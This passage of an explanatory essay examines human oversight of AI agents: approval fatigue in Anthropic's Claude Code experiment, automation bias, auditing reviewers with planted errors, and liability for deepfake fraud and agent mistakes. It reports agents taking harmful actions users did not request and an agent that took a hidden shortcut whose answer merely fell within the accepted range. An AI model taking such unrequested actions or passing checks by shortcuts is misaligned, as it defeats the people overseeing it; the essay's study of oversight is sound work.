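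The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If a person could overrule the check, and approved the same 910 commands, the two together would stop only 143. People would probably do better after seeing a warning, but the experiment didn't test this. A company that says it has "both automatic checks and human review" should explain what happens when the two conflict.

A person may be more useful reviewing only what software has flagged. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 89% of the dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 890 that are dangerous and 9,990 that are harmless. The reviewer would see about 11,000 requests instead of a million, and about one in 12 would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The 1% is invented, but any check with a low false-alarm rate would have a similar effect.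 The reviewer would not see the 110 dangerous requests that the check missed.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because nearly all requests may deserve approval. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, however. This shows that people are willing to say no when they are only occasionally asked about what they want. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, since they may reject plans because they want something different.

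Many users have also removed themselves from the loop. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. A company that relies on its staff to approve each action should check whether they still receive approval requests.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own settings and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes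 changes to systems that customers depend on. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and careful, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that one more approval click in a long session would help much.

### When people and AI decide together

Research on other kinds of decisions had already raised doubts about human review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when people were more accurate than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was more accurate. These experiments used older systems, but if AI is now better at more tasks, the same pattern would make it harder for a reviewer to improve the result.

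A person can also fail to correct an AI system because they don't object to what it recommends. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring or lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce discrimination, some from a system that was not, and some received none. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, says the researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. The professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More time or better explanations might not have changed that.

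Experience gives reviewers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate. Explanations can make the problem worse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

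People who supervise AI agents take shortcuts too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using such shortcuts because they save time and usually work.

A high rate of agreement between a person and a system is hard to interpret. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That would be excellent oversight if the tool was wrong only in the other 5% and the police corrected it each time, but their review would have done more harm than good if they overruled it at random. To tell which is closer to the truth, an auditor has to find out how often the tool was wrong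 and what the police did in those cases.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest person bears the moral and legal responsibility, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it at that person's expense.

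The EDPS gives the example of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. One of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching television on her phone. American crash investigators also faulted Uber for not doing enough to make sure drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that hardly ever needed help.

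Anthropic's figures show how the same thing could happen in an office. If company policy makes employees responsible for every action they approve, and they refuse only 5% of dangerous requests late in a session, they will be to blame for the other 95%.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. It argues that the policies can then do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let officials blame its operator. The EDPS describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its makers counted on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

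Green wants agencies, before they introduce an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. This requirement could delay useful systems. But Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can collect such evidence without putting anyone at risk, at least when the errors are easy to imitate.

### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh (2026) explain in *The Oversight Fallacy* why an approval button is not enough. They studied a computational biology laboratory testing AI agents on its everyday tasks and identified four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies these conditions to an agent that asks an office worker for permission to delete a folder.

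| Condition | What the worker needs | How the request can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | The worker doesn't know that the agent sometimes confuses similar folder names |
| Observation | A clear view of what the agent has done and is about to do | The request shows a file path but not what the folder contains |
| Control | Ways to limit the agent beforehand | The agent can delete files anywhere on the company's network |
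| Intervention | A chance to stop or reverse the action in time | "Approve" deletes the folder permanently |

Passi and Singh found that developers tend to focus on intervention and sometimes control, and to neglect knowledge and observation. A confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has been doing. They quote OpenAI's promise to users of ChatGPT's agent that "you're always in control". This promise also makes users responsible for noticing when to use that control.

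One example shows how an error can escape a reviewer who sees only the result. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

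A well-chosen signal can be far more useful to a reviewer than a full record. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents worked together to find which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record ran to 7,230 words. Checking it would have taken longer than looking up the answer. By contrast, one of the biologists could check an analysis of a walking fly with a simple graph of its left and right legs. The legs should move alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong.

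This evidence comes mostly from one laboratory and doesn't measure how many more errors people would catch if all four conditions were met. It is more useful for finding out why a review fails than for proving that a review works. Even when a review meets all four conditions, reviewers can still develop approval fatigue.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves the person to deal with rare emergencies, but the person needed that routine work to keep the skills that emergencies require.

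Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, tired users who approve anything fluent would teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. They don't show that this has happened.

The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests in one session, and a break might have restored their attention. Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about longer-term effects largely on software developers' self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays. A company can address fatigue with shorter sessions, but addressing a loss of skill would require people to keep doing some of the work without AI.

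Mitchell and colleagues also reply to people who expect the problem to solve itself. Some think users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts, often faster than its user can follow. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong, and tired people may not read them. Others think well-aligned AI will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any agent will be perfect, partly because the people it serves can want conflicting things. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but not a reason to expect them to catch technical errors that software finds more often.

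### Decisions that should stay with people

Finding errors is only one reason to involve a person. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It’s an Ethical Position* calls keeping humans in the loop a moral decision, because someone has to be responsible when AI affects people's lives. Someone who loses a welfare payment or a place at university can reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the outcome. The GDPR gives people that right in many cases where it allows fully automated decisions.

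Hit rates don't settle these cases because there is no agreed correct answer to whether a family's hardship justifies an exception, or how a hospital should weigh one patient's needs against another's. Anthropic could count how many testers caught the dangerous command because it knew which command was dangerous. Even if software predicted the usual decision more reliably than any official, the public might still want an official who could depart from it and would have to defend doing so.

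But this argument supports giving people authority, not just asking them to approve a stream of recommendations. An official who signs 300 automated decisions a day has not listened to anyone or weighed the decisions. The European experiment on hiring and lending also shows that people with authority may use it to serve their employer rather than the person whose case they are deciding. To protect rights, a reviewer needs time for each case and independence from the organisation's targets, and an outside body must be able to hear appeals.

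Often, people can set an agent's goals and limits, decide on exceptions and hear appeals, while software checks thousands of routine actions for known dangers. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they are willing to make choices of this kind.

### How to audit the claim

An auditor can test a human review in much the same way as Anthropic did.

1. **Write the claim so that it could turn out to be false.** "A person reviews every payment" only describes a procedure. "A clerk stops payments to the wrong account before the money leaves" can be tested.

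2. **Check the reviewer's authority.** Ask who last overruled the system and what happened to them. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally change how an algorithm classified unemployed people, but some managers discouraged or banned it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly sent debt notices to welfare recipients, targets rewarded staff for processing many notices rather than for getting them right.

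3. **Check time and information.** Divide the length of the shift by the number of items. Someone with 400 requests in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, without a break. Then take a few known errors and see whether the reviewer's screen shows what is needed to recognise them.

4. **Plant errors that can't do any harm.** Airport X-ray systems do this by adding images of fictional weapons to pictures of real bags, then telling the screener whether they spotted them. The planted errors should include subtle ones and appear at random times throughout the shift. They should also be rare, because people pay more attention when errors are common.

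5. **Count hits and false alarms for each part of the shift.** The false alarms help to explain a drop in hits, as the example below shows.

6. **Run the automatic checks on the same errors.** Fill in a table like the one for Anthropic's experiment, and count the errors that only the person caught.

7. **State what the person adds.** For example: "Out of 200 planted errors, software caught 170 and reviewers caught 12 of the other 30. They also wrongly stopped 3% of harmless requests."

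In this invented example for the fifth step, reviewers catch half as many planted errors by the end of a shift. The last two rows each show a way this could happen.

| Part of the shift | Planted errors caught | Harmless requests stopped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 40% | 5% | |
| Last two hours, version A | 20% | 2.5% | Reviewers approve half the requests without reading them |
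| Last two hours, version B | 20% | 5% | Reviewers still read the requests but tell good from bad less well |

In version A, the company should send fewer requests or shorten the shifts. In version B, it should also check whether the later requests are harder or include less information for reviewers.

A handful of planted errors is too few to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch five out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Combining results from many reviewers and shifts gives a better estimate and avoids judging one employee on a few unlucky misses.

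Adding a second reviewer may not fix a weak review. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would catch about 25%. In practice, both would probably miss some of the same commands, and each might check less carefully because the other is also checking. An auditor should measure how many dangerous commands the pair catches rather than assume that two reviewers catch twice as many as one.

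Companies can also look for warning signs that take less effort to measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can show when attention is slipping, but not how many errors get through. They are also easy to game, since an employee judged on review time can leave a request open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use this monitoring to judge workers' performance. Staff should know that the company plants errors, though not when, and managers should use the results to improve the job rather than to punish people.

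*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes asking whether reviewers could still do the work without the AI. A company can find out by regularly giving them some cases without the AI's answer. This also shows whether they would have decided differently on their own, and gives them practice.

Planting errors can make reviewers more alert, which is why airports do it. The catch rate from an audit may therefore be higher than on an ordinary day, and a company that wants to keep quoting that rate should continue planting errors after the audit.

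## Deciding when responsibility should move

An audit may show that a reviewer misses most dangerous actions, and an experiment may show that listeners cannot recognise a cloned voice, but neither result shows who should take over the task. Giving it to someone else prevents harm only if they would do it better. Even if they would not, there may be a good reason to make them bear the loss.

### Proposals for a trigger

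The clearest existing rule for moving responsibility away from a user concerns self-driving cars. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommended it for Great Britain, and Parliament put it into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government first assesses whether a car can drive safely and legally even if nobody is watching the road. If it can, legal responsibility for how the car drives while the system is on moves from the person in the driving seat to the company that put the car forward for approval. An insurer compensates injured people without making them prove fault.

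The two commissions relied on research into what they call the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to watch over a task than to do it, and they respond poorly once their attention wanders. The commissions concluded that the law should not hold people watching over a task accountable for failing to notice problems. The same reasoning applies to someone who spends hours approving an AI agent's requests.

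The approach used for self-driving cars fits fraud less well. A self-driving car's user stops being responsible because the car has passed a test. The argument for protecting fraud victims is that they cannot tell fake from real, but no detector has passed a comparable test. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) lists detecting cloned voices during live phone calls as an open problem. The law may therefore have to shift fraud losses away from victims before anyone can reliably detect fakes for them.

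Security engineers have a procedure for moving tasks, but not responsibility, from people to systems. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor tells designers to list every point where a system relies on a person, automate what they can, work out how people will fail at the remaining tasks, and give them better support. If people still fail too often, designers reconsider automated tools that first seemed too unreliable, because people may be even less reliable. Cranor would leave people the tasks that require knowledge of context, such as judging whether an email attachment is suspicious.

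Green puts the burden of proof on agencies that want to rely on human oversight. They would have to show evidence for it, and the public would have to review and approve that evidence before an agency could adopt an algorithm. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

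### Five questions

The following procedure combines these proposals with the economics of liability. It is a synthesis, and no statute or court has adopted it.

1. Do users fail under realistic conditions? A fair test surprises people, keeps fakes rare and counts false alarms. The reason for failure matters too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates whether the signs of a problem are available in time from whether a person can notice them. More time or training may help with signs that people overlook, but not with signs that aren't there.

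2. Is there a cheap outside check? It should work however good the fake is, and the user should be able to do it at the moment it matters.

3. Can another party prevent more harm at an acceptable cost? The cost includes that party's own false alarms, even when customers or speakers bear them.

4. Can the victim find that party, and can it pay? If it can't, it may still deserve a legal duty, but someone else will have to cover the loss.

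5. What should stay with the user?

The rules for self-driving cars offer a good model for deciding when responsibility should move. A car may prompt its user to take over only if it gives a clear signal that people can see, hear and feel, allows enough time to respond, and limits the danger if the user doesn't respond, at a minimum by stopping in its lane. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected a wider duty for users to react to obvious events such as a burst tyre, because they thought this was too much to expect of people who had been told they could stop paying attention.

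A bank's warning can meet similar conditions, but a general reminder to beware of deepfakes meets none of them. The bank can explain what is wrong with this particular payment, hold the money long enough for a telephone call, and cancel the payment if the customer doesn't reply.

### Why one accuracy threshold will not do

The accuracy users need to remain responsible for spotting fakes depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each missed fake and each false alarm causes. A fixed cutoff, such as 70% accuracy, would be simpler but would ignore these differences.

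Suppose a person catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine items, which is better than people did in most tests of video and voices. Suppose also that flagging or checking a fake always prevents the loss, and that flagging or checking a genuine item wastes a fixed amount. The table uses only invented inputs to compare the total cost of three policies per 1,000 items.

| | Unexpected calls asking for money | Videos in a social media feed | An AI agent's requests |
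|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes or dangerous actions per 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from each one missed | £5,000 | £20 | £10,000 |
| Cost of each false alarm | £10 | £1 | £20 |
| Total cost if the person accepts everything | £250,000 | £20 | £10,000 |
| Total cost if the person relies on judgment | £51,900 | £204 | £5,996 |
| Total cost if the person checks everything | £9,500 | £999 | £19,980 |

The person is equally accurate in all three situations, but the best policy differs. For the calls, it is best to ring back every time without trying to judge the voice. For the videos, the person's suspicions do more harm than good. The person's judgment is worth relying on only for the agent's requests, and even there software might do better.

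Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formula behind such results, which they apply to choosing airline passengers for quicker screening. Adapted to fakes, it is

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake) × (genuine items / fakes)

An item is worth flagging if the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a fake as from a genuine item, where β is about 0.04 for the calls, 50 for the videos and 2 for the requests. Relying on judgment is better than accepting everything only if the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is greater than β. This person's ratio is 80/20, or 4, which is high enough for the requests but far too low for the videos. Relying on judgment is better than checking everything only if the share of fakes missed divided by the share of genuine items accepted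 is less than β. That ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, which is too high for the calls.

Someone who caught 80% of fakes would be useful with the videos only if they flagged no more than 1.6% of genuine clips. That requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 3, which Scurich and colleagues say researchers rarely report for any diagnostic test. They list 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test. The person in the example could also flag only the most blatant fakes, but even the ideal threshold for flagging would save only about 60p per 1,000 videos.

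When missing a fake does serious harm, changing how suspicious people must be before they act can help more than training them to spot fakes. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, modelled the costs and benefits of measures against phishing. Their results suggest that correcting people's bias towards one answer has a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing emails from real ones. Similarly, persuading people to call back more readily may do more good than teaching them to recognise a cloned voice.

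The formula can't determine how many delayed genuine payments are worth one prevented theft. Scurich and colleagues call that kind of trade-off a subjective value judgment. The commissions likewise left ministers to decide how much risk from self-driving cars is acceptable, but insisted that the standard be measurable.

### Three cases

The table gives a verdict for each case, with the task, the legal duty and the loss decided separately.

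| | Customer pays after a cloned-voice call | Viewer shares a generated video of an official | Employee approves an agent's destructive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer calls back on a saved number, and the bank checks the payment | The platform looks for signs of AI and reviews clips that spread quickly | Software checks every action, and the employee decides a few important ones |
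| Legal duty | Banks hold unusual payments, and telephone companies authenticate numbers | The developer marks its output, and the platform labels it and hears appeals | The employer limits the agent and keeps backups, and the developer makes requests clear |
| Loss | The two banks, apart from a small excess | Whoever knowingly made or spread the fake | The employer, which can claim from the developer if the product was defective |

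Nobody seems to have tested whether parents can recognise a clone of their own child's voice on a live call, but people struggle to tell strangers' real voices from cloned ones even in calm conditions. Calling the child back is an easy check, but a frightened parent may not think of it in time. The bank can help by holding an unusual payment for an hour and telling the parent to ring the child first.

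Banks are easy to find and can pay, so they should refund her first and then recover what they can from other firms at fault. She should bear the whole loss only if the bank proves that it held the payment and gave her a specific warning, and that she let the payment go ahead without trying to call.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a risk in letting a court weigh up a victim's fault. In its experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases that included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first they could assign part of the fault to the AI system itself, and 36% did so in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, so the participants had to reassign its share. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company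 behind it.

Scaling up everyone else's share in proportion would produce much of that shift. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or user received a larger share than proportional scaling would give. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. Such increases matter because some American states award nothing to a victim who is even slightly at fault. The effect may be smaller for voice scams, since only 16% of the judgments in the kidnapping case blamed the AI at all. Still, a refund rule avoids the problem because nobody has to decide what percentage of the fault is the victim's.

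If a scammer uses a cloned voice to impersonate a bank, the bank should give customers a way to check that a call is genuine. *BVI* (2026) points out that a brand name on the screen is not enough, because the screen is the easiest thing for an attacker to control. It also concludes that Australia's new duties require banks to be able to prove afterwards which calls they made.

Suppose a generated clip shows a mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe, and a viewer forwards it to her neighbours. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) observes that responsibility for deepfakes often shifts to users because they are judged not sceptical enough. But in a feed where nearly everything is genuine, more scepticism would mostly make people disbelieve real announcements.

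A quick look at the city's website would have settled the matter. People can't be expected to check every video they watch, but it is reasonable to advise them to check an alarming claim before passing it on. This should remain advice, because a legal duty would discourage people from sharing warnings of real emergencies, and courts could hardly examine every share made in good faith. A viewer who keeps spreading the clip after learning that it is fake should be treated differently, because she is knowingly deceiving others.

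The platform can read hidden marks and see how fast a clip is spreading, but it can't reliably recognise an AI-generated clip that has no marks. A regulator should therefore fine the platform for skipping required steps, such as reading the marks, not for every fake it misses. Otherwise the platform's safest choice would be to delete genuine political videos. Gao and colleagues recommend telling users how and why a platform flagged their content as AI-generated, which would also make appeals easier.

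This verdict leaves some harm uncompensated. The person who made the clip may be impossible to find, and no payment can undo a day of public confusion.

An AI agent asks an employee for permission to delete a folder of customer records. It is her sixtieth request that afternoon, and she approves it. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, she is unlikely to notice a dangerous request that late in a session, while software would catch most dangerous requests. Her employer can also prevent most of the damage, even if no one detects the danger, by keeping backups and denying the agent access to records it doesn't need. The employer chose the agent and decided how many requests she would see.

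She should still make some decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person deciding individual cases only when they exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer. She needs the power to stop the action, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the intention to do the job properly. These requirements also help to decide when blaming her is fair. If the request showed only a file path, she lacked the facts. After 60 requests, she may also have been unable to stay attentive. The employer could fairly discipline her if she ignored a clear warning that the folder held the only copy, but it should still bear the customers' losses.

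The employer and the developer need to agree in advance how they will share responsibility. In a data-loss case from Nguyen and colleagues, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking, and saw no separate fault in the company behind it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that until the EU's postponed oversight duties apply in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. A company buying an agent should therefore write down who tests the human review, how many errors it must catch and who pays when it fails.

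### Moving responsibility back

A decision to protect users can become outdated, and the British law on self-driving cars allows for this. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government must monitor how approved cars perform and publish annual reports, and it can suspend or change an approval.

For fakes and agents, several developments could justify giving users more responsibility:

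- Users get a check that works. If telephones could reliably confirm that a call came from a relative's own device, a customer who ignored a failed confirmation might fairly bear more of the loss.
- Refunds make people careless. Good evidence would be a rise in losses among customers who know about refunds, compared with similar customers who don't.
- The new controls cost more than they save, for example because a bank holds too many genuine payments.
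- Employees turn out to catch many planted errors that software misses, in which case they should review more of the agent's actions.

Whoever wants to move responsibility back should have to show that users succeed under realistic conditions.

Different parts of the arrangement need different timetables. People and detectors should be tested at least every six months, and sooner after a major new generator appears, because results can change within months, as YouTube's did with OpenAI's content. A company should retest its human review whenever it changes the agent's model or permissions. Regulators could review loss figures every year but change the refund rule only every few years, because firms need time to build controls and customers to learn their rights. These intervals are judgments, and a regulator should be able to act sooner against an individual firm that is doing serious harm.

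### The objection from paternalism

Protecting people from their own judgment can seem to treat them as incapable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, only because it will supposedly benefit them.

Most of the measures in the three cases don't interfere with the user. A refund, a watermark or a check on an advertiser leaves her free to pay or share as she likes. Restricting companies to protect deceived customers doesn't override the customers' choices either, because they haven't agreed to be robbed. A critic could still call such restrictions paternalistic, like a ban on manufacturing cigarettes, but that ban also affects informed smokers who accept the risk.

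Holding a customer's payment interferes with her. The strongest defence of doing so is John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, it is permissible to stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage. Soft paternalism is the view that interference is justified only for this purpose. A parent who sends bail money after hearing a clone of her daughter's voice wants to help her daughter, and a short hold lets her find out whether her daughter needs help. The hold doesn't imply that she is unintelligent, since a cloned voice also fooled the chairman of a private bank.

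The objection becomes much stronger once the customer knows the facts. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that adults have a right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. If a customer understands that an investment is very risky and still wants to make it, the bank should not keep blocking the payment for her own good.

A Singapore law lets police order banks to restrict the account of a suspected scam target, according to The Star's *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts* (2025). Sun (2024), in *How did S'pore end up needing 'nanny' laws to save scam victims*, wrote that people too stubborn to believe they have fallen for a scam would have to be "treated like a child". Police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Police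 had lifted one early, two had reached the limit of five extensions, and nine were still in effect. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests.

These are hard cases because the person may have heard the police's explanation and rejected it. Someone still under a fraudster's influence is arguably mistaken about the facts, which would justify a further delay. But the police can be mistaken too, and the restrictions are broad. The ministry decided not to prioritise less strict ones, such as transaction limits, because banks would have to make significant changes to their systems. An order like this is defensible if it is short, leaves the person money for everyday expenses and allows an independent appeal, but repeated extensions make it much harder to defend.

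Firstpost reports that the authorities intend the orders to allow time to persuade the victim, and that anyone who still sends money after an order has lapsed is accountable for the result. That is a fair place to end the protection, because a customer who has the facts and insists on making the final decision should also bear the loss.

Banks can avoid much of the objection by letting customers choose protections in advance, when nobody is pressing them for money. A customer could choose a 24-hour hold on large payments to new payees, or name a relative for the bank to call. If the bank later held a payment or called the relative, it would be following her own instructions.
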